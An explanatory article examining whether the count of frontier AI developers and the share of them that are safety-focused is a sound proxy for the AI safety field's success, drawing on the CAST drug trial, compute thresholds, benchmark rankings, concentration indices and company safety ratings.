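# The number and safety focus of frontier AI developers as a measure of the AI safety field's success

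## What the indicator claims and why it is used

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. By one measure, the AI safety field has made good decisions if there are fewer frontier developers or if a larger share of them is safety-focused, meaning that they accept slower progress or lower revenue to reduce severe risks. The developer count, N, is the number of frontier developers, which depends on how close to the frontier a company must come to qualify. The safety share, S, is the proportion of them that is safety-focused. A company that only advertises its concern for safety is called safety-branded and does not count as safety-focused.

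The AI safety field is a loose collection of researchers, non-profit organisations, policy specialists, company teams and donors who try to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the grants of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field now called Coefficient Giving. They are most concerned about extreme misuse (such as engineered pathogens), loss of human control over AI agents, and change too fast for institutions to absorb. Open Philanthropy began this work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety organisations has grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

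Members of the AI safety field can influence who builds frontier AI by founding, funding, working for or campaigning against a developer. They disagree about how well they have made these choices. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which 17 specialists were asked about the AI safety community's big mistakes. There was no consensus, but one of the more common answers was that the community had supported the leading companies and so helped to start a race, in which developers hurry or cut safety effort because a rival might get there first. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and pessimistic organisation, so the interviews don't show how widely this view is shared.

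*Have we already lost*, an essay from April 2026, judges the field by similar signs. It estimates that Anthropic now employs a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and lists this among the reasons for pessimism, but adds that it "isn't clearly a bad thing in itself". If the plan is for a careful company to win and then use its lead to adopt safer, less competitive methods, that company needs a concentration of talent.

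How advanced AI turns out would be a better measure of the field's success, but that will be known too late to be useful. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A funder who made a grant in 2015 might therefore wait decades to learn whether it helped, and would have to make many more grants in the meantime. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Even if AI turned out well, nobody could compare that outcome with what would have happened if the field had made different choices.

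### What a proxy has to do

So people use a proxy, something they can observe now in place of an outcome they can't observe yet. Medical statisticians have studied proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints, for decades, because measuring deaths in a trial takes far longer than measuring blood pressure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal case, in which the treatment affects the final outcome only by changing the surrogate.

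The same reasoning carries over to AI developers. Let D be a decision by the field, such as funding a company, and let Y be how well things turn out, with higher values better. Then

dY/dD = (∂Y/∂N)(dN/dD) + (∂Y/∂S)(dS/dD) + ∂Y/∂D

The left side is the quantity of interest, the total effect of the decision on the outcome. On the right, dN/dD is how much the decision changes the number of developers, and ∂Y/∂N is how much a change in that number changes the outcome when everything else is held fixed. Their product is the decision's effect through the number of developers. The next product is its effect through the safety share. The last term, ∂Y/∂D, is its effect through any other path. The calculus is not meant literally, since a company either exists or doesn't, but the equation helps keep track of the separate effects.

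An observer who uses the indicator sees only that N or S has moved, and infers the sign of dY/dD from that. This inference can be difficult even in ordinary cases, because one decision can push N and S in opposite directions. Suppose there are four frontier developers, one of them safety-focused, and a group of safety researchers founds a fifth that is also safety-focused. N rises from 4 to 5, which counts as harm, while S rises from 25% to 40%, which counts as a benefit. The verdict depends on how much each change affects Y, which nobody has measured. To use invented numbers, if an extra developer lowers Y by 2 units and every ten percentage points of S raise it by 1 unit, the founding does harm, lowering Y by half a unit. If ten points of S raise Y by 2 units instead, the founding does good, raising Y by one unit.

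### Where the inference fails

The decision may not have caused the change in the indicator. N can fall for reasons unrelated to safety, most obviously cost. Berger and Oehlsen put capital spending on AI data centres at over $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the figure for 2015. If a company drops out because it cannot afford to build the next model, N falls, but the safety field deserves no credit. S is even easier to misread because it is a fraction. It rises when a careless developer goes bankrupt, even if none of the remaining developers has become more careful. Likewise, a safety-minded donor who backed a new developer is not to blame for increasing N if other investors would have provided the money anyway.

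Alternatively, the decision moved the indicator, but the indicator affects the outcome in the opposite direction from what people assume. Fewer developers could mean less racing, but could also give a handful of people control that nobody else can check. There is little work on which effect is larger, and *Slowing AI reading list*, compiled in 2023, notes the scarcity of research on how the number of competing labs relates to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The sign of ∂Y/∂S seems more certain, but it is also disputable because a careful developer is still one more competitor.

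Observed correlations would also not show whether having fewer frontier developers improves or worsens safety. A government that takes AI risk seriously might license only a few developers and also respond well to accidents. Countries with such governments would have low counts and good outcomes, even if the low counts contributed nothing.

The decision may also affect the outcome directly, without changing the indicator, and the term ∂Y/∂D represents this effect. People who join a frontier developer leave other jobs, some of which may have involved criticising frontier developers. *Have we already lost* makes a similar complaint, that the safety community no longer exists independently of Anthropic. A commenter called that an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organisations. The steady growth in the number of organisations supports the commenter, but it doesn't show where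 the most skilled people work. If the complaint is even partly right, supporting a safety-focused developer could raise S while weakening the outside scrutiny that keeps such a developer honest, and S would not reflect that loss.

A further difficulty is that the formula treats every developer as interchangeable. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists questions that the statistician VanderWeele recommends asking of any surrogate, including whether the treatment might change the surrogate for different people than those for whom it matters. For example, public pressure might keep a small, cautious company out of the market but have no effect on a large, reckless one. A lower N might well be good on average, but lowering it in this way achieves nothing.

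### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors had good reason to treat the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate for survival after a heart attack, though it later proved unreliable. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, and drugs could suppress the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

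The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this. Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded, then randomly assigned the responders to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo covered 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour.

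The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The trial continued with moricizine alone until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it early, again because of excess deaths.

The abstract reproduced in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks, so these signs gave no warning of the extra deaths. The investigators could not explain the deaths. They knew that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which were the surrogate, because they had selected patients in whom the drugs did so. They could not tell from the trial whether the suppression itself did harm or the drugs killed in some other way.

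Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. An action improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives a stricter version in terms of average causal effects, in which the treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. The paradox can occur even when the surrogate is strongly correlated with the outcome, or is proven to cause better outcomes. Proof that a higher safety share makes the world safer would therefore not show that a particular decision to raise the share made it safer.

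*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses three conditions from earlier work by Parast and colleagues that rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, and the treatment must not make high values of the surrogate less likely. The third and most demanding condition is that, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treated do at least as well as the untreated. Testing this for AI would require comparing worlds with the same N and S, some in which the field took the decision and some in which it did not, and nobody has such worlds to compare.

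The medical analogy also fails here. The CAST investigators could identify a bad proxy because 743 people took a placebo and deaths could be counted within two years. The AI indicator has no control group and, so far, no final outcome, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for as long as people rely on the indicator. However, CAST does not discredit proxies in general. A proxy that fails for one kind of decision may work well for another, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the result to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial.

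Many philosophers treat the case as a lesson in trusting outcome statistics over a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's reply that this reading leaves out the drug companies, whose financial interests shaped the evidence. Frontier developers also have an interest in how outsiders measure S, since a reputation for safety helps them recruit staff.

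### What the field has said about intermediate goals

Having fewer developers, or more careful ones, is what people in AI governance call an intermediate goal. It is worth pursuing only if reaching it makes a good final outcome more likely. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that such goals are hard to find. For many goals, he could not say whether achieving them would be good or bad, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead. He said that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it was confident in.

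Uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm (sign uncertainty) raises the cost of each expected unit of benefit. In Muehlhauser's illustration, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so each expected unit costs $25,000. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops from 40 units to 10, and the cost per unit rises to $100,000. A funder with a fixed cost-effectiveness threshold would probably turn the grant down, even though its chance of success is still 40%.

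Muehlhauser later wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks comes from dozens of people who work for years, largely out of public view. As arguable examples of such progress, he mentioned government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical research. Though the list was not exhaustive, all of its items are specific safeguards or pieces of work rather than changes in the number of developers.

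Open Philanthropy commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to carry out the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the think tank's researchers wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The researchers asked each person for a "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI well, and for a view on funding each of 53 intermediate goals. They also asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

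The survey's public description does not list the 53 goals or report how respondents rated a lower developer count or a higher safety share. A summary of the results is in a shared folder, which Rethink Priorities later opened to anyone with the link, but it still expects readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The survey's design is public and anyone may quote it, but it is not evidence for or against the indicator. The answers are also dated. In a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of the survey's authors noted that the team did the work before ChatGPT, and expected later readers to notice some "odd omissions".

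## Counting frontier developers

N, the number of frontier developers, depends on which companies qualify. Deciding that takes judgement, though it seems to take less than rating how careful the companies are. Reasonable definitions give counts from two to a dozen, and in the autumn of 2026 the counts from two versions of the same method moved in opposite directions within three weeks.

### Legal thresholds

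Lawmakers have mostly relied on computing power, or compute, because a developer can estimate it before training is finished. The unit is a single arithmetic operation. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

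Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning.

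The choice of threshold affects which developers are counted. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A count based on compute can also miss an efficient developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same year and reported test scores close to those of the leading American models. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

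A fixed threshold also becomes easier to cross as chips get cheaper. More companies pass it each year, including some that are falling further behind the leader, so N can rise even as fewer companies remain near the frontier.

SB 53 adds a revenue test. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. But past revenue is a poor guide to capability. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell, and a company like that could train a frontier model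 and still count as small.

Another option is to count the companies that present themselves as frontier developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. This count is a poor choice of N because it leaves out any reckless developer that publishes no framework, which makes S look higher than it is.

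### Distance from the leader

Test scores are closer to what most people mean by the frontier. An analyst counts the developers whose best model scores within a chosen number of points of the leading model.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that suits this purpose. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its fifth edition, v5, came out on 27 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports the leading score of 65 in November. OpenAI's 62 follows from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which describes a five-point gain on a model that had scored 57. Google's 61 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*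 (2026). Meta's 50 follows from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put Meta nine points behind a Google model that then scored 59. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the other three developers' scores when it launched v5.

| Developer | Model | Score on v5 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
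| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 15 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z AI (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

Among the developers listed in the table, a window of 4 to 14 points contains three, a 15-point window four and a 20-point window five. The count of three therefore depends less on the exact window chosen than the others do. The table omits SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Alibaba, Xiaomi and Mistral, so the counts for the wider windows are minimums.

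The width of the window is easier to judge in weeks or months. OpenAI gained its five points in the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a five-point window includes developers up to eleven weeks behind, and a 20-point window includes those up to ten months behind. This conversion is rough because it is based on one company's progress over one autumn.

The window is measured down from the top score, so N can fall when the leader improves, even if no other developer gets worse. When v5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and the best models from Google and Meta scored 50. A five-point window included two developers and a ten-point window included four. Three weeks later, the five-point count had risen to three because Google had caught up, and the ten-point count had fallen to three because Anthropic had pulled away from Meta. Someone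 who thinks fewer developers are safer could have reported progress using the ten-point window or failure using the five-point window.

Scores from different editions don't belong in the same table. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model a score of 61 on 3 September. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that had become too easy and added harder tests of long projects and documents. After a further revision, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and on v5 it scores 57. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, scored 58 on the edition that gave GPT-6 Astra 53. Comparing that 58 with the earlier 61 would have put OpenAI three points ahead, when it was five points behind.

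In that September edition, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within five points of the top score. At least eight developers were within 20 points: those two, SpaceXAI (whose Grok 4.7 scored 46), Xiaomi, Z AI, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Including Google and Meta would probably have brought the count to ten. The 20-point count from the v5 table is half that. Missing entries explain part of the drop, but the harder tests also spread the scores out. DeepSeek was within 20 points of the top score in September but 26 points behind the leader on the day v5 appeared.

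Even within one edition, a score depends on how long the model is allowed to work. Artificial Analysis scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. That 23-point range is wider than the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot AI in the table. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One step down, it ties with its rivals at 62.

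Other measures of capability produce different leaders. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the order reverses when only software engineering counts. On the Arena platform, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. In the last full week of November, Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the overall top ten, and OpenAI was absent, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the votes by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The best Chinese model came 22nd but trailed the leader by only 39 points. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, that gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. By this measure the frontier is much more crowded than the Intelligence Index suggests.

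Neither measure is neutral. Arena records what people like rather than what a model can do. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, which may count against Chinese developers. One of its largest components relies on AI judges made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Artificial Analysis mixes the judges to limit favouritism. No public ranking includes the models that developers keep to themselves, so a company may be closer to the lead than its score suggests.

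### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise found "no consolidation of the race in 2025".

The lead kept changing quickly in the autumn. Anthropic was in first place when v5 came out on 27 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google took the lead the next day with a score of 59. Anthropic had regained it by 17 November. Google's best model was eight points behind on 27 October, so a five-point window would have excluded Google the day before it took the lead.

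A developer looks weakest just before it releases a new model, so a count on any single day depends partly on when developers release their models. A more sensible count includes every developer that has been within five points of the lead at some point in, say, the past six months. This method gives at least four developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Google all came that close between July and November 2026. Counts on the individual dates for which scores are given here are only two or three.

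Although the lead changes often, one or two laboratories at a time have held it for most of the period since late 2022, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The number of developers behind the leaders can grow quickly, though. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring above 50 on the edition then in use. By mid-July, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z AI and Meta had joined them.

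### Open-weight models and the world count

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the models. N is the number of companies that train frontier models, so it excludes the many people who get similar capability from open-weight releases but could not have trained such a model themselves. The closer open-weight models are to the leading model, the more N leaves out.

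The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader depends heavily on the tests used. On the last edition before v5, it was 3 points. On v5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, but Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. The best models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Z AI, were 26 points behind. The difference was especially large on scientific research tasks, of which DeepSeek's model passed 13% and GPT-6 Astra passed 63%.

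Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers, up from a minority. The gap may have widened because open-weight developers had tuned their models to public tests or accidentally trained on the answers. But v5 also contains harder tests, so comparing the editions can't show how much of the gap comes from either cause. Open-weight models also don't lag on every test, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one of the coding tests when v5 launched.

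All three of these open-weight developers are Chinese, and they are easy to overlook in a count that covers only Western companies. In mid-July 2026 a five-point window held Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, which makes two Western developers and three worldwide. In November it held Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Western count had risen to three while the world count had stayed the same. If a second Chinese developer had been inside the window in July, the world count would have fallen as the Western count rose. (The July scores come from an older edition, so part of Moonshot AI's disappearance may be due to the new tests.)

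Policy can also lower the Western count while raising the world count. Suppose there are four Western frontier developers and two Chinese ones. A strict licensing law drives two of the Western companies out of the market, and three more Chinese companies then reach the frontier because they can win the customers those two lost. The Western count falls from four to two, while the world count rises from six to seven. Most of the AI safety field works in Western countries and has more influence there, so the Western count is a natural measure of the field's efforts. But a dangerous model can do harm wherever its developer is based, so the world count is the better guide to risk.

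### The effective number of developers

All of these methods treat a company as either in or out, and a giant then counts the same as a company that barely qualifies. Economists avoid this by weighting companies by size. If s₁ is the first developer's share of the market or of total compute, s₂ the second's, and so on, the effective number of developers is

N_eff = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two units of compute picked at random belong to the same developer. When all N developers have equal shares, the formula gives N. The result falls as the shares become more unequal.

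If five developers had shares of 40%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the squares of those shares would add up to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.335, so the effective number of developers would be 1/0.335, or about 3.0. If each had 20%, the effective number would be 5.0. A plain count would be five in both cases.

N also doesn't reflect the size of the developers that merge. If any two of the five unequal developers merge, N falls to four. The effective number falls from 2.99 to 2.94 if the two smallest merge, but to 1.5 if the two largest do.

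Competition authorities call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and usually write shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, which corresponds to an effective number below about 5.6. A market of five equal developers would therefore count as highly concentrated.

The formula requires true shares, which test scores can't provide. Dividing each score in the v5 table by the total and treating the results as shares would give the seven developers an effective number of 6.6, as if they were nearly equal, because scores on the index are bunched together. A model with half the leader's score may have far less than half its customers. Revenue shares are better for studying the market, and compute shares are better for studying who could train the next frontier model. However, developers don't publish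 comparable figures for their compute, and they use much of it to serve customers rather than for training.

The effective number can also give too little weight to a small but dangerous company. Three developers with market shares of 49%, 49% and 2% have an effective number of 2.1, barely more than the 2 for two equal developers. That may be reasonable for a measure of market competition, but one badly secured model could cause a catastrophe even if its developer's market share is small.

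### What counts as one developer

Every count assumes clear boundaries between developers. A merger lowers N only if both companies were frontier developers beforehand. When xAI became part of SpaceX in 2026, N stayed the same because SpaceX had no frontier models. However, SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue, so income from rockets and satellites now helps the AI business qualify as large. In 2023, Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Because they already had the same owner, this lowered N only in counts of laboratories rather than companies.

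Partial ownership is harder to handle. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and it both competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's major investors and suppliers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it agreed to invest in Anthropic a month later. In China, Alibaba develops its own Qwen models and has also invested in Moonshot AI.

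These companies still decide separately what to train and release, so merging them in the count would be wrong. But an investor with stakes in two rivals gains less when one beats the other, and a supplier can favour one customer over another. One solution is to calculate the effective number twice, first with the linked companies separate and then with them combined. In the invented example, if a developer with 40% owns part of the one with 10%, combining them lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.4. The true degree of independence lies between the two figures, depending on how much control the investor has.

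The suppliers that developers share should be counted separately. If five developers all rent computing power from the same two cloud companies, five organisations still decide which models to build, but either cloud company could interrupt the work of several developers at once.

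## Measuring how safety-conscious a developer is

To calculate the safety share, S, an analyst has to decide which developers are safety-focused. Outsiders have to judge a company by its leaders' stated beliefs, its policy commitments, its safety spending and what it has given up to reduce risk, though they rarely see such sacrifices. These kinds of evidence differ mainly in how easily a careless company could produce them.

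### Beliefs, policies, spending and conduct

Speeches, interviews and signatures on open letters show which risks a company's leaders want to be seen taking seriously. They are the easiest evidence for a company to produce, so agreeing that AI is dangerous proves little. Denial is more informative, because a company whose leaders think catastrophic risk is a fantasy has no reason to pay to reduce it.

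Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known rating of AI companies, found that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down frontier risk. Elon Musk, by contrast, personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Yet the reviewers found his company xAI largely silent on policy and saw no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

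A written policy, such as a frontier safety framework, sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for, which results would trigger stronger safeguards and who decides. This lets outsiders notice when the company breaks its own rules. But a company can write a policy that never constrains it, by keeping the thresholds vague, letting executives overrule the safety staff or rewriting the policy when a threshold comes close. The Future of Life Institute reports that few thresholds are quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

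Spending on staff, computing power and research is harder to fake, but a company can choose what to call safety. It can count a team that stops its chatbot from embarrassing the company, even though that work also protects sales. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to report how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, separating immediate product safety from longer-term work. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" people, all on immediate product safety. OpenAI pointed to its foundation's $25 billion commitment, but that money is for curing diseases as well as making society resilient to AI.

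Promising resources for safety work is also weaker evidence of safety-consciousness than providing them. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that they had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The strongest evidence is a developer voluntarily acting against its commercial interests, such as by delaying a model, turning down a contract or supporting a law that would bind it. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which must also have been expensive for Anthropic, but the suspension is not evidence of how careful the company is because Anthropic did not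 choose it.

Even voluntary costs can mislead, because a reputation for safety is worth money. Let c be the cost of a safety measure, b the value of the reputation it brings and v the value that a careful company places on the reduction in risk itself. A careless company adopts the measure if b > c, and a careful one adopts it if b + v > c. The measure therefore tells them apart only when

b < c < b + v

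Suppose b is $50 million and v is $200 million. Both companies will adopt a measure that costs $10 million, but only the careful one will adopt one that costs $100 million. Neither will adopt one that costs $300 million, so refusing it doesn't prove a company is careless. If customers and regulators start to reward safety more, b rises, and careless companies adopt measures that only careful ones used to take.

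### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The first edition of its Safety Index covered six companies (Hardin 2024, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures*). The fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine.

FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, using public documents and a 35-question survey. They grouped the indicators into six domains:

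- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous abilities
- current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability
- governance and accountability (4), including legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10)

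Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0.

The table combines the scores from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the results the institute published in 2026.

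| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |
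| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 (F) |

Of the seven companies in both summer editions, only xAI scored lower in 2026, even though the 2026 edition criticises the four leading companies for retreating from their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's score rose by 0.02. A weakened pledge mostly affects one of the six domains, and better testing or disclosure can offset it in the others. The panel and the indicators also changed slightly between editions, so small changes in score mean little. In existential safety, the domain closest to the risks that S is about, the best grade in 2026 was a D+.

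The rated companies have said little in reply. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral's models are open-weight, which makes some indicators much harder to satisfy, such as stopping users from training the safeguards away. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer the survey. After the December 2025 edition, xAI sent The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies," and Google DeepMind gave the newspaper a general assurance that it would keep innovating on safety.

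Outsiders have raised more serious doubts. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that the top-rated company, Anthropic, also faces questions about whether the US military used its technology in a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

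The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has a stake in two of its indicators. One is whether a company completed FLI's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which FLI lists among its own projects. A careful company that considers a ban bad policy would lose credit. The effect is small, though, since the two indicators would make up about 3% of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally.

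A bigger problem, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, is that its evidence comes mostly from what companies choose to publish. It can't verify their claims, and it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It has too little information to grade some important matters, such as how much a company spends to prevent the theft of its model weights.

### Other ratings and voluntary commitments

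SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the companies' written frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes its scoring on 65 criteria, which runs from 0% if the framework doesn't mention a practice to 100% if the company carries it out in an exemplary way. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated all five weak or worse. It has since updated its ratings. FLI bases its safety-frameworks domain on SaferAI's criteria, but its own panel does the grading.

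In the same month, FLI's Safety Index also put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. But it ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI ranked Meta slightly higher. Both rankings could be right, since a company can have a mediocre framework and a strong research programme.

How developers rank on safety can depend on which practice is rated. On his website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning how to handle dangerous AI, he gave Google DeepMind 26%, the highest score of the seven companies he rated, and xAI 0%.

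Ratings of policies are older than both of these projects. An early rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge gave Amazon 58%. It praised the physical security of the company's data centres and took off points because Amazon had not committed to outside audits. A score like that measures how complete a document is, so a company could raise it by writing more.

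Checking whether companies kept a particular promise avoids some of these problems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that have published one. That is at most 60% of the companies that promised.

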